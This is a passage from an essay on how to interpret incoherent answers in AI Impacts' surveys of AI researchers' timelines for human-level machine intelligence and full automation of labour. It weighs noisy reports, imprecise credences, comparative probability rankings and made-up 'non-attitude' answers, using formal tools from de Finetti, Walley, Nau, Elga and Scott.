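On this reading, the answers determine very little about researchers' credences. The average reports for 2047 are 50% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL, so the entailment assumption implies only that the bias in the HLMI wording is at least 30 points higher than the bias in the FAOL wording. If the HLMI wording is unbiased, researchers on average give 50% to HLMI by 2047, and their 50% year for FAOL is 2047 or earlier. If the FAOL wording is unbiased, they give at most 20% to HLMI by 2047, and their 50% year for HLMI is 2116 or later. Both wordings may also be biased. The framing gap leaves the same uncertainty about which answer is unbiased, but the gap is smaller, with answers of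 2040 and 2057 for the same event.

A larger sample doesn't remove a bias that all respondents share. Grace and colleagues note that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate, but this works when errors differ from person to person. Ariely and colleagues explain that when people start from the same underlying confidence, the average of their estimates approaches the expected report as the number of judges grows. If the question shifts everyone's reports in the same direction, the expected report includes that shift.

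So the defender has to know which wording is unbiased, or how biased each one is, and the survey team has said that it doesn't know which framing is more accurate. A record of accuracy wouldn't settle the matter either. If a forecaster says two-thirds on many days and it rains on only half of them, Lindley and colleagues suggest reading his two-thirds as a half. AI Impacts could eventually do something similar with the nearer milestones in its survey, by checking which framing gave better dates. But the model separates the error in a person's credence from the error in her report of that credence, and a record of outcomes shows only their combined effect. If the fixed-years answers turned out closer to the real dates, researchers may report their credences more faithfully under that framing, or they may be too optimistic and the framing may happen to push their answers later.

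Stability, which Brown and Lindley proposed as a measure of precision, can't identify the bias either. A researcher who always thinks of surgeons when she reads "occupation" may give the same low answer every time. Asking her to reconcile the two answers would at least produce a coherent pair, and Lindley and colleagues accept that this could often replace their formal procedure. But again, we couldn't tell from her answers whether she had these credences before the question or formed them in answering it.

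## Reading the answers as points within imprecise credences

The noisy-report reading assumes that a researcher has a definite credence, even if her answers don't report it accurately. But she may not have one. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to say how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Your evidence doesn't favour 54% over 18%, and thinking faster wouldn't change that.

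Whether HLMI will arrive by 2047 is a bit like the toothpaste case. A researcher knows far more about machine learning than anyone knows about the bag, but she probably knows nothing that makes 40% a better answer than 35%. If a range describes her state of mind better than a number does, and the survey accepts only one number, she has to pick a point from the range. If she picks a high point for HLMI and a low one for FAOL, she gives the same answers as the worked respondent without misreporting anything.

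### Sets of probability functions

Philosophers represent an imprecise credence as a set of coherent probability functions. The lower probability of a proposition is the smallest number any function in the set assigns it, and the upper probability is the largest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members hold different precise opinions.

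A set of credence functions contains more information than the ranges it gives. If you know nothing about a coin's bias, your range for heads might run from 0 to 1, and so might your range for tails. These ranges don't show that your credences in heads and tails must add up to 1, although they do in every function in the set.

Isaac Levi, one of the main defenders of sets of credences, thought that a person can be torn between opinions much as a committee can. James Joyce defends them because a single number doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. For example, suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another coin, of unknown bias, has never been tossed. Someone with precise credences will probably give heads 0.5 in both cases, but someone with a set of credences can give heads exactly 0.5 for the tossed coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the other.

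Peter Walley explained the two bounds as prices. The lower probability of A is the highest price a person would pay for a $1 ticket on A, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which she would sell one. Between the two prices she does neither. De Finetti had assumed that anyone unwilling to buy at some price must be willing to sell at it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Walley built his theory on Smith's work. Walley's theory allows for the bettor who buys only below 30 cents and sells only above 60, who was a problem for the betting account of credence.

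### Avoiding sure loss and full coherence

Walley had two standards for such prices. A person avoids sure loss if no combination of trades at her prices loses money whatever happens. In symbols, let P̲(A) be her buying price for a ticket on A, and let 1_A be 1 if A is true and 0 if it isn't. For any tickets A₁, …, Aₙ and any amounts a₁, …, aₙ that are not negative, there must be some outcome in which

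a₁(1_A₁ − P̲(A₁)) + … + aₙ(1_Aₙ − P̲(Aₙ)) ≥ 0.

Lecture slides from NC State (2022) give an equivalent test, which is that at least one probability function fits inside all her bounds.

Walley's stronger standard also requires the bounds to be tight, meaning that for each bound, some probability function that fits all the bounds reaches it. He called this coherence, but "full coherence" avoids confusion with ordinary coherence, which applies to single probabilities. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, explains it in terms of trades. A person falls short of full coherence if the trades she accepts commit her to paying more for some ticket than the price she has named for it.

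The two numbers from the respondent in the worked example show how the standards differ. Her commitments depend on whether we read each number as a buying price or a selling price.

| 50 cents for HLMI | 20 cents for FAOL | Result under the entailment assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Highest buying price | Lowest selling price | Sure loss of at least 30 cents |
| Highest buying price | Highest buying price | No sure loss, but she should pay up to 50 cents for FAOL |
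| Lowest selling price | Lowest selling price | No sure loss, but she should sell HLMI for anything above 20 cents |
| Lowest selling price | Highest buying price | Full coherence |

If both numbers are buying prices, she is saying that HLMI is at least 50% likely and FAOL at least 20% likely. Nobody can exploit these prices. But a FAOL ticket pays whenever an HLMI ticket does, so someone who would pay 50 cents for HLMI has reason to pay 50 cents for FAOL, and her 20 cents is needlessly cautious. As *Convex Imprecise Previsions* points out, avoiding sure loss doesn't require a person to price a ticket at least as high as another that never pays more, though full coherence does.

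The first row is the ordinary Dutch book. The last row is the one that could save her from it, with her 50% as the top of her range for HLMI and her 20% as the bottom of her range for FAOL.

### Ranges that are not imprecise credences

Forecasters often give a range of dates, but their credences can still be precise. A researcher who puts 10% on HLMI by 2032 and 90% on HLMI by 2090 might say that it will probably arrive between those years. She has given two points on a single probability curve.

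A confidence interval describes an estimate from a sample. With 1,714 respondents, an interval around AI Impacts' average HLMI answer for 2047 would extend less than three percentage points either way. More respondents would narrow it without making anyone's opinion more definite. If every respondent had a credence range from 15% to 50% and answered 50%, the interval would have no width.

Someone can also have a precise credence and not know what it is. Levi insisted on separating this case from a credence that is indefinite even to a person who knows her own mind. Suppose a respondent must choose between a ticket that pays if HLMI arrives by 2047 and one that pays the same amount if a red ball is drawn from an urn with 30 red balls in 100. If her credence in HLMI is exactly 0.30, she is indifferent, and an extra cent on either ticket would make her prefer it. If it is 0.37, the HLMI ticket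 is better for her even if she can't tell. If her credence ranges from 0.15 to 0.50, the functions in her set rank the tickets differently, and they still do when either ticket pays an extra cent.

An imprecise credence is also not a probability distribution over precise ones. Suppose the respondent gives equal weight to a function with HLMI at 50% and FAOL at 55%, and to another with HLMI at 15% and FAOL at 20%. Averaging the two gives 32.5% for HLMI and 37.5% for FAOL. If she acts on those averages, she has precise credences, and her answers of 50% and 20% are misreports of them. This reading of her answers works only if she keeps both functions without averaging them.

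### How wide the ranges have to be

Suppose her set contains those two functions, unweighted. Both respect the entailment assumption. Her 50% for HLMI comes from the high function and her 20% for FAOL from the low one, and no function in the set gives both numbers. Her ranges span at least 0.15 to 0.50 for HLMI and at least 0.20 to 0.55 for FAOL.

She also avoids the sure loss. The bookmaker needed her to buy an HLMI ticket for 50 cents and sell a FAOL ticket for 20 cents. With these ranges she pays no more than 15 cents for HLMI and asks at least 55 cents for FAOL, so she turns down both trades.

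Other sets would work, but none can be much narrower. Any function that gives HLMI 50% must give FAOL at least 50%, and any function that gives FAOL 20% must give HLMI at most 20%. So each of her ranges must extend at least from 20% to 50%, though it may have gaps. The same holds for dates. For one person's set to contain both of the 2023 survey's 50% years, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, some function must put FAOL's 50% year no later than 2047 and another must put HLMI's no earlier than 2116. Her range for each milestone would then span at least 69 years. The framing gap requires a much narrower range, since 17 to 34 years for HLMI's 50% year would cover it.

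Widening the answers by a margin of error is not enough. Nau (1981), in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, treated incoherence as a linear programming problem, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear constraints. A bettor searches for bets that win whatever happens, while the price-setter searches for a probability distribution that fits the prices. Nau showed that these searches are dual versions of the same program, so exactly one succeeds. If the bettor succeeds, the program can also find the smallest cut the price-setter must take on each ticket to remove the sure win.

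For the respondent, this means finding the smallest cut v for which some coherent pair, x for HLMI and y for FAOL, satisfies

x ≥ 0.50 − v, y ≤ 0.20 + v and y ≥ x.

The solution is v = 0.15, with x = y = 0.35. She pays at most 35 cents for HLMI and asks at least 35 for FAOL. Each price has moved by 15 cents, and together the two changes equal the 30 cents she would have lost. With equal weights, Nau's method gives the same correction as least squares. If she has half as much confidence in her FAOL answer, the HLMI price moves by 10 cents and the FAOL price by 20, so they meet at 40 cents, compared with 44 under least squares.

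Nau also proposed asking people for a buying price and a selling price, which he thought simpler than asking how large their errors might be. The constraints can then narrow the stated ranges. With a margin of 20 points around each of the respondent's answers, HLMI runs from 30% to 70% and FAOL from 0 to 40%, and she now avoids sure loss. But because HLMI can't be likelier than FAOL, HLMI can be at most 40% and FAOL at least 30%, so both ranges narrow to 30–40%. Her original answers lie outside that range. They stay within the narrowed ranges only if the margin is at least 30 points, which is a lot of imprecision to attribute to someone who typed a single number.

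### Evidence that people hold ranges

In the Health and Retirement Study, Pamela Giustinelli, Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari asked older Americans for their chances of developing dementia and of needing long-term care. Respondents could say whether a number was exact and, if not, give a range. Nearly half had imprecise probabilities, and almost a third of those with precise ones had rounded their answers. In earlier work, Manski and Molinari found that most answers to such questions were multiples of five, and argued for reading a rounded answer as an interval.

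Rounding alone can't explain the gap between the respondent's answers in the worked example. If she rounds to the nearest ten, her 50% could stand for 45% and her 20% for 25%, which still leaves a gap of 20 points.

People who work on AI report something similar. In a 2021 survey, 44 people, most of them researchers in AI safety or governance, estimated how likely the future was to go drastically worse than it could have, first because humanity did too little technical safety research and then because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. One safety researcher answered 68% and 63% but added that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood could easily move the answers by tens of percentage points. Another respondent gave ranges of 10–50% and 10–90% instead of single numbers. A third could take up viewpoints on which both probabilities were below 10% and others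 on which they were much higher, and had no settled way of combining them, which is close to Levi's description of a divided person. Of the 43 who gave single numbers, 32 chose a multiple of five for the first question.

These comments are about AI risk, not timelines, and they are weaker evidence for imprecise credences than they seem. A person whose credence is precisely 68% today and precisely 40% tomorrow could truthfully have written the remark about mood. The respondent who gave ranges explained them by saying that his or her credences were unstable, which could also be true of precise credences that change over time. Giustinelli and her colleagues' question is better evidence, because it asked people about their opinions at the time they answered. AI Impacts has not asked its respondents a similar question, so nobody knows how many of them have ranges 30 points wide.

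### Elga's sure gain

Elga thinks a perfectly rational person would never have an imprecise credence. He offers you two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other, and tells you about both in advance. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it isn't. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it isn't. Taking both wins you $5 whether or not H is true.

Someone with a precise credence takes bet A if her credence in H is below 60% and bet B if it is above 40%, so she always takes at least one. Suppose instead that your credence in H ranges from 10% to 80%. Bet A then has positive expected value on some credence functions in your set and negative expected value on others, and the same is true of bet B. If you may therefore refuse each bet, as seems natural, you may refuse both and give up a sure $5, which Elga finds absurd in a person who cares only about money.

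Someone could make the respondent a similar pair of offers, first to sell her a FAOL ticket for 30 cents and then to buy an HLMI ticket from her for 40. By the high function, buying the FAOL ticket gains her 25 cents in expectation and selling the HLMI ticket loses her 10. By the low function, buying loses her 10 cents and selling gains her 25. It seems she may decline each offer, although accepting both would gain her at least 10 cents whatever happens to AI.

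Elga considers several rules that would forbid refusing both bets. You could bet as if your credence were the midpoint of your range, here 45%. But then a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45 to you, and if that much precision is acceptable in a price, there was no reason to avoid it in a credence. You could let each choice narrow your range, so that refusing bet A makes you more confident in H. But then putting on a rain poncho should make you more confident that it will rain, although you have learned nothing about the weather. Or you could require your choices to fit together as a sequence. Elga replies that bet B pays the same whether or not anyone offered you bet A earlier, so the earlier offer should make no difference to someone who cares only about money.

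Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, answers that Elga evaluates bet A as if bet B weren't coming. A person who knows about both should consider what she will do about bet B when deciding on bet A. Chandler also notes that Elga supports his main premise only by inviting the reader to agree with it. A slightly weaker premise is compatible with at least one well-known rule for choosing with imprecise credences, though the most permissive rules violate even the weaker one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has since acknowledged in an erratum that one kind of rule does forbid refusing both bets. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele think refusing both can be legitimate, and that the rule forbidding it gives odd advice in other cases.

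The dispute matters less for the survey than for the theory of rationality. Elga's claim is about perfectly rational people, and he allows that some of the rules he rejects may suit people who fall short of that. If he is right, a researcher whose credence is a range is not perfectly rational, but her answers may still be points in that range.

### Dilation and very wide ranges

New evidence can widen an imprecise credence, an effect philosophers call dilation. In a version of Roger White's example, someone who knows whether HLMI will arrive by 2047 paints over the heads and tails marks on a fair coin. He writes the true statement, either "HLMI by 2047" or "no HLMI by 2047", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. He tosses the coin and it lands with "HLMI by 2047" showing, so it landed heads if and only if HLMI will arrive by 2047. The respondent's credence in heads was 0.5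 before the toss, but now it has to match her credence in HLMI by 2047, which ranges from 0.15 to 0.50.

White thinks this suggests that something is wrong with imprecise credences, since a person who is ignorant about HLMI seems to have learned nothing about the coin. But the result looks less odd if we consider one credence function at a time. Someone with a precise credence of 0.15 in HLMI should doubt that the coin landed heads when "HLMI by 2047" comes up, because she thinks the claim on that side is probably false. The set widens only because its functions assign different credences to heads after the same evidence, as people with different opinions would.

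White raises a further objection, about someone completely ignorant of HLMI whose credence in it ranges from 0 to 1. Whichever side comes up, her credence in heads will spread from 0 to 1. She knows this in advance, so it is hard to see why her credence should be 0.5 now. Defenders reply that the two possible results are different sets of functions with the same range, since they differ on which side is showing. This is probably right, though it makes the range a poorer summary of what she thinks. Wheeler (2021), in *Comment*, says that Walley's theory escapes several other puzzles about updating but not dilation. In a survey, then, a wide range needn't mean little evidence, because two equally reliable sources that contradict each other can also produce a wide range.

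A more damaging worry is that a wide enough range accommodates any pair of answers. Someone whose set contains every coherent probability function can answer 90% for HLMI and 5% for FAOL without contradicting herself. But she could never learn anything from evidence that leaves both possibilities open. Some of her functions give HLMI a probability of 0 and others give it 1, and such evidence changes neither, so her range stays from 0 to 1. Narrower ranges can shift. For example, if some evidence is four times as likely if HLMI arrives by 2047 than if it doesn't, it moves a range of 15–50% to about 41–80%. Researchers' average date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so they don't seem immune to evidence.

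The bounds of a moderate range are also suspect. A researcher who can't defend 40% against 35% can hardly defend 15% as a lower bound against 14%. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry replies that a set of functions is a model of a complicated state of mind, and that we should complicate the model only as far as the problem demands. That is reasonable, but it means the researcher's bounds are no more exact than her answers were.

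### Picks that always fall on the same side

Even if every researcher has wide ranges, arbitrary picks from them would not produce the survey's results. Let a respondent's range for HLMI run from a to b and her range for FAOL from c to d. Every function in her set gives FAOL at least as much as HLMI, so c ≥ a and d ≥ b. Suppose that she picks a point some fraction λ of the way up whichever range the question concerns. Her FAOL answer then exceeds her HLMI answer by

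(1 − λ)(c − a) + λ(d − b),

which is never negative. The fraction can differ from person to person, and each person can choose it at random. As long as it doesn't depend on which question she gets, the average FAOL answer should be at least as high as the average HLMI answer, apart from sampling error. In all four waves FAOL came out more than fifty years later.

So the wording has to strongly influence where in their ranges people pick. If everyone had the worked respondent's ranges, the averages would be 50% and 20% only if every respondent picked the very top of the range for HLMI and the very bottom for FAOL. Wider ranges would allow less extreme picks, but they would also mean that researchers are even less decided about the future of their own field. The framing gap raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because the fixed-years answers come out later even though the range for HLMI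 is the same under both framings.

The rescue fails if respondents report a single coherent best guess within the range, as they might be expected to. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, argues that precise and imprecise probabilities describe two aspects of a single vague credence, and combines them in one model by adding a best-guess probability to the range. This is an attractive picture of what people do when they have to fill in a box. But if the best guess is one coherent function, both answers come from it, and FAOL is at least as likely as HLMI. The rescue needs the respondent to use the high function for tasks and the low function for occupations.

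A defender of the imprecise reading could say that each wording brings different considerations to mind. That may well be true, but defenders of precise credences say the same when they add a bias for each wording, and defenders of fragmentation say something similar. On the imprecise reading, unlike the bias reading, neither answer is wrong. Unlike on fragmentation, the whole range should be available to the respondent whichever question she gets.

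AI Impacts could test the imprecise reading by asking for the lowest and highest reasonable probability alongside each answer. If the reading is right, the group that gets the FAOL question should give lower and upper bounds that are on average at least as high as the HLMI group's, even though its single answers are far lower. If the HLMI group instead gives about 40–60% and the FAOL group about 15–25%, the ranges conflict just as the single answers did. Anyone who held both ranges would buy an HLMI ticket for 40 cents and sell a FAOL ticket for 25, losing at least 15 cents whatever happened.

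## Reading the answers as rankings

A researcher who can't say whether the chance of HLMI by 2047 is 35% or 40% may still be sure that machines will be able to drive trucks before they can perform surgery. Perhaps all her opinions about AI are like this, and her survey answers only rank events by how likely she thinks they are. Philosophers call a ranking of propositions as more, less or equally probable, without numbers, a comparative probability. On this reading, the worked respondent's answers of 50% and 20% show only that she thinks HLMI by 2047 is more likely than FAOL by 2047.

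Rankings may also describe people more realistically than precise credences, because a ranking can leave some pairs of claims unranked. Konek says in *Comparative Probabilities* that he has no opinion on which is more likely, copper costing more than £2 a pound in 2025 or nickel costing more than £3. He doesn't think they are equally likely either. Anyone with a precise credence in each would have to consider one more likely or both equally likely.

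### When a ranking fits a probability function

De Finetti proposed five axioms for comparative probability:

- A certain truth is likelier than an impossibility.
- Nothing is less likely than an impossibility.
- If A is at least as likely as B, and B at least as likely as C, then A is at least as likely as C.
- For any A and B, either A is at least as likely as B or B is at least as likely as A.
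- If C can't be true together with A or with B, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C".

Any ranking that comes from coherent credences satisfies all five conditions. De Finetti conjectured in 1951 that, conversely, every ranking that satisfies them fits some probability function. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample with only five possibilities.

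We can build it with weights. Suppose HLMI will arrive in exactly one of five periods, a to e, and give the periods weights of 0.9, 2, 2.9, 3.9 and 6. Rank every combination of periods by its total weight, except that "a, c or d", which weighs 7.7, goes above "b or e", which weighs 8. This ranking obeys de Finetti's axioms. No other combination weighs between 7.7 and 8, so the switch changes no other comparison. The last axiom doesn't constrain the switched pair, because the two combinations share no period and together include all five.

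But no probabilities fit the ranking. It puts d above "a or c" (3.9 against 3.8), "b or c" above "a or d" (4.9 against 4.8), and "a or e" above "c or d" (6.9 against 6.8). Matching probabilities would have to satisfy

p(d) > p(a) + p(c)
p(b) + p(c) > p(a) + p(d)
p(a) + p(e) > p(c) + p(d).

Adding these and cancelling leaves p(b) + p(e) > p(a) + p(c) + p(d), the opposite of the comparison we switched.

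Dana Scott's condition from 1964 rules such rankings out. Take two lists of propositions such that, whatever happens, the lists contain equally many truths. Scott's condition forbids ranking every proposition on one list at least as high as its partner on the other, and some proposition strictly higher. The five-period ranking breaks it:

| Ranked higher | Ranked lower |
|---|---|
| d | a or c |
| b or c | a or d |
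| a or e | c or d |
| a, c or d | b or e |

Each column contains two true propositions if HLMI arrives in period a, c or d, and one if it arrives in b or e. Someone with this ranking would pay a little to swap a $1 ticket on each proposition on the right for a ticket on its partner. After all four swaps, she would have paid four times for tickets worth exactly as much as the ones she started with. Scott proved that, with finitely many possibilities, a complete ranking that meets his condition and de Finetti's first two axioms fits at least one probability function.

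People's rankings have gaps, and Konek distinguishes several weaker ways a ranking can fit a probability function. The most lenient standards only forbid comparisons that no probability function allows. More demanding ones also require a person to make the comparisons that follow from those she has already made. The difference is similar to the one between avoiding sure loss and full coherence.

### Whether credences are more than rankings

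Comparativism is the view that a person's credences consist entirely of her comparative judgements. On this view, we can describe credences with numbers only because a theorem like Scott's shows that numbers can represent the ranking those judgements form.

Elliott uses length to explain the general idea. Numbers can represent lengths because objects already stand in certain relations, such as one being at least as long as another, and can be laid end to end. "Twice as long" therefore has a meaning that doesn't depend on centimetres, since one stick can be as long as two copies of another laid end to end. For "twice as confident" to have a meaning of this sort, something in belief has to correspond to laying objects end to end.

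The natural candidate is "or", applied to propositions that can't both be true. A person would be twice as confident in A as in B if she thought A exactly as likely as "B or C", where C excludes B and is just as likely as B. But her ranking may contain no such C. Suppose someone considers only three outcomes for HLMI, and compare two sets of credences:

| HLMI arrives | One set | Another set |
|---|---|---|
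| Before 2050 | 45% | 40% |
| Between 2050 and 2100 | 35% | 35% |
| Later or never | 20% | 25% |

Both sets rank the three outcomes, and every combination of them, in the same order. If only the order has meaning, they describe the same state of mind, and there is no fact about whether she thinks an early arrival is 2.25 or 1.6 times as likely as a late one. Yet the two sets lead to different choices. Suppose she can choose between a ticket that pays 50 cents if HLMI arrives before 2050 and one that pays $1 if it arrives after 2100 or never. With the first set, the tickets are worth 22.5 and 20 cents, so she should take the early ticket. With the second, they are worth 20 and 25 cents, so she should take the late one.

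Elliott points out that many theories of rational belief and decision assume there are meaningful differences between credences that rank things in the same order. If there are none, those theories need revising. He prefers to look for the meaning of the numbers in how beliefs combine with desires to produce preferences, which is where the two tickets differ.

A comparativist can reply that three outcomes are too few. If the person also has opinions about draws from an urn of 100 balls, she can say whether "HLMI before 2050" is more likely than drawing one of the 42 red balls, which distinguishes a credence of 45% from one of 40%. Konek describes another approach, from Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti, in which people rank quantities as well as propositions. A travel agent may expect more visitors to Hawaii than to Acapulco without having an estimate for either. Someone is then "twice as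 confident in A as in B" if she ranks a quantity that equals 1 if A is true, and 0 otherwise, the same as a quantity that equals 2 if B is true, and 0 otherwise.

These replies recover exact credences for people who can make such fine comparisons, but not for a researcher who has no idea how likely HLMI by 2047 is compared with drawing one of 42 red balls. On the comparativist view, no exact number is her credence, so in her case the view is close to the imprecise reading.

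### The reversal is already a reversal of order

The conflict between HLMI and FAOL remains when we drop the numbers, because the entailment assumption is a claim about order. De Finetti's axioms are enough to show this. Let D be "FAOL by 2047 without HLMI by 2047". D is at least as likely as an impossibility. HLMI by 2047 can't be true together with D, or with an impossibility, so the last axiom allows us to add it to both sides. "D or HLMI" is then at least as likely as HLMI. Under the entailment assumption, "D or HLMI" is the same as FAOL, so FAOL by 2047 has to rank at least as high as HLMI by 2047. The respondent ranks it lower. Her comparison fails even the most lenient standards, since no probability function that respects the entailment allows it.

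Treating each respondent's numbers as marks on a private scale doesn't help either. The group averages keep their order as long as each person uses the same scale for both questions, just as they do with noise.

A better reply for a defender of rankings is that the respondent may never have compared FAOL and HLMI. The survey doesn't ask which is likelier by a given year. If it did, she might immediately say FAOL, and the order of her two numbers would turn out to be an accident of answering the questions separately. This reply removes the conflict by not counting the order of her numbers as an opinion. The drawback is serious, because someone who answered only the HLMI question would then have ranked almost nothing, apart from HLMI by a later year above HLMI by an earlier one.

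The conflict also extends beyond FAOL. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) shows that respondents put HLMI earlier than the automation of their own occupation, AI researcher. Under the entailment assumption, machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do an AI researcher's work. Respondents estimated when that occupation would be automated before they were asked to name a job that would be among the last to go. Searching for the hardest job therefore can't explain this part of the reversal, though thinking about particular occupations still might.

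### Rankings under the two framings

The framing gap is a different case. If asking for probabilities instead of years pushed every milestone later by a similar proportion, the dates would move and the order would stay the same. AI Impacts published the median answers under both framings in 2016, which makes a rough test possible:

| Milestone | Median years until a 50% chance | Median chance within 20 years |
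|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| HLMI | 40 | 10% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| FAOL | 90 | 0.01% |
| Occupation named as among the last | 100 | 0% |

The two columns come from different people, who were asked with different wording, and the order is the same in both. Both columns also contain the reversal, with HLMI before "AI researcher" and FAOL, so a ranking can evidently be robust to framing without being coherent.

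The bottom two rows are also in the wrong order, and this time the same people answered both questions. FAOL requires every occupation to be automatable, including the one the respondent has just named, so she can't coherently expect FAOL to come first. This matters little, though, because the difference is small, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives a median of 100 years for FAOL, which would make the two equal.

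The rankings agreed less closely for the narrow tasks. AI Impacts asked each respondent about four of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech in a noisy room. Ranking the tasks by median 50% date under one framing and by median 20-year probability under the other gives a rank correlation of about 0.6, where 1 would mean identical orders. Much of the agreement comes from four tasks that both groups thought were hard: proving publishable theorems, matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, writing a best-seller, and translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document. Without these four, the correlation falls to about 0.4.

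Some pairs of tasks change order depending on whether respondents gave probabilities or years, which a uniform stretching of dates could not cause. Respondents who gave probabilities put a 95% chance on AI transcribing speech in a noisy room within 20 years, and 25% on it beating the best Go players after no more practice games than those players have had. Respondents who gave years put the Go task slightly earlier, at 8.5 years against 10 for transcription.

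Still, these data are crude. As few as 24 people answered about a task, and they were split between the two framings. Fifteen of the 32 tasks share a median date of exactly 10 years, so their medians can't rank them against each other. A low correlation could reflect small samples as easily as unstable opinions. In 2023 each task received about 250 estimates, but the published dates for tasks combine the two framings, so they can't be used to compare them. Grace and colleagues have released the anonymised responses, so someone could repeat the test with much better data.

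Part of the framing gap remains when the answers are read as rankings, however the milestones are ordered. Saying that HLMI is "as likely as not" by some year compares it with its own negation, which requires no numerical probabilities. In 2016 the median respondent who gave years put the even chance 40 years away, while the median respondent who was asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%. So at least half of the first group ranked HLMI within 40 years at least level with its negation, and at least half of the second ranked it clearly lower. Both could be true of the same population only if it were split into two equal camps, with nobody between 30% and 50%. De Finetti's axioms require a person to compare every proposition with its negation, so a defender of the ranking interpretation can remove the framing gap only by giving up this comparison and keeping only comparisons between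 milestones.

### Rankings across waves

The task rankings also changed between waves, although theorem proving stayed last among the 32 tasks that the 2016 and 2023 surveys share. The combined 2016 forecasts put the Putnam competition and best-seller tasks 33 or 34 years away, and working out the physical laws of a virtual world about 15 years away. The 2023 forecasts put the physical-laws task 12 years away and the other two within ten. Part of this change came between 2022 and 2023, when the 50% date among respondents who gave years moved about 6 years earlier for the best-seller and about 3.5 years later for physical laws.

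For occupations, the evidence is more indirect. Grace and colleagues report how far the 50% dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 in the same framing. The date for truck driver barely moved, while the others moved by about 3 years for retail salesperson, 6 for surgeon, 12 for HLMI, 22 for AI researcher, 32 for the occupation named as among the last to be automated, and 38 for FAOL. Milestones that were further away in 2016 moved further. We would expect this if people had shortened all their timelines by a similar proportion, which would preserve the order, but the shifts don't prove that the order was preserved.

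Opinions should change when the technology does, so a change of order between waves needn't mean that anyone was confused. A stable order can also be wrong. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* compares the 2016 forecasts with a random assignment and finds slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest. Its author also thinks that text generation and coding progressed faster than the researchers had forecast, and games and robotics more slowly.

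All of these are rankings of averages, and a ranking of averages need not match any one person's ranking. Suppose two researchers expect task X in 2030 and task Y in 2031, while a third expects X in 2070 and Y in 2030. The averages put Y about 13 years before X, although two of the three researchers put X first. In the 2023 survey, each person answered about four of the 39 tasks, and so ranked about six of the 741 possible pairs. The published order of tasks combines thousands of these partial rankings from different people.

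A respondent's ranking of milestones can't, on its own, show how expectations for one milestone changed between survey waves. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which means that the 2023 group was more confident than the 2022 group that HLMI would arrive by a given year. Rankings can't support that comparison unless both groups also ranked HLMI against a common standard, such as draws from the same urn. Reading the answers strictly as rankings therefore loses the trend in HLMI dates.

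Following a ranking over time requires asking the same people twice, for example to see whether someone who once expected AI to replace surgeons before AI researchers still does. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Baobao Zhang and colleagues recontacted respondents to the 2016 survey three years later and could match 49 people's answers. The researchers they contacted for the first time in 2019 put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2060, not significantly different from the 2016 result. But a group average can stay the same while individuals change their answers in opposite directions, and only matched answers can reveal those changes.

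## Reading the answers as attitudes, or as no evidence

The readings so far assume that a researcher's answer comes from some opinion about when machines will match people, even if that opinion is vague or badly reported. Two other readings don't make this assumption.

On the first reading, the worked respondent uses her numbers to express feelings. Her 50% for HLMI might convey excitement about her field, and her 20% for FAOL might convey loyalty to the people whose jobs would go. On the second reading, she had no view and made up numbers to fill in the form.

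Her answers are a poor guide to 2047 whether they express her feelings about AI or are simply made up, so people often confuse the two readings, but they lead to different predictions. Feelings about AI can last for years, so someone who expresses them should give similar answers next month, and her answers to related questions should lean the same way. Someone who made up a number has no reason to give the same one again.

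### Answers made up when asked

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic evidence for made-up answers in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used a study that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Many people switched sides between interviews, and about as many did so over four years as over two. If people had been gradually changing their minds, more would have switched over the longer period. Converse proposed that a minority held firm views and never switched, while everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. If 20% hold firm views, 40% of all respondents will change sides between any two interviews, however far apart. Political scientists now call such random answers "non-attitudes".

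Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people with steady opinions would produce much the same pattern if vague questions added random error to their answers. This is the noisy-report reading again, and it is hard to rule out with yes-or-no answers. Converse's test also needs at least three interviews with the same people, and the 49 researchers whom Baobao Zhang's team matched between 2016 and 2019 answered only twice.

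When people can write any percentage they like, their answers cluster at 50%. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, traced this to people using the phrase "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. Fewer people answer 50% when they mark their answers on a visible scale from 0 to 100.

The fixed-years framing, with its empty boxes for percentages, invites this. Suppose a share u of respondents write 50 because they don't know, and the others have an average credence of p. The average answer is then

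(1 − u)p + 0.5u,

which is the noise formula with d = u/2. If 40% of respondents did this, an average credence of 10% would come out as 26%. But the formula leaves 50% where it is, so these answers can't explain why the fixed-years group reaches 50% so much later than the fixed-probabilities group.

Coin tosses can't explain the conflict between HLMI and FAOL either. Suppose that a share s of respondents make up their answers, and that the rest report coherent credences faithfully. The second group's FAOL average is at least as high as its HLMI average, so the made-up answers have to account for the whole shortfall of about 30 points in 2047:

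s × (average made-up HLMI answer − average made-up FAOL answer) ≥ 0.3.

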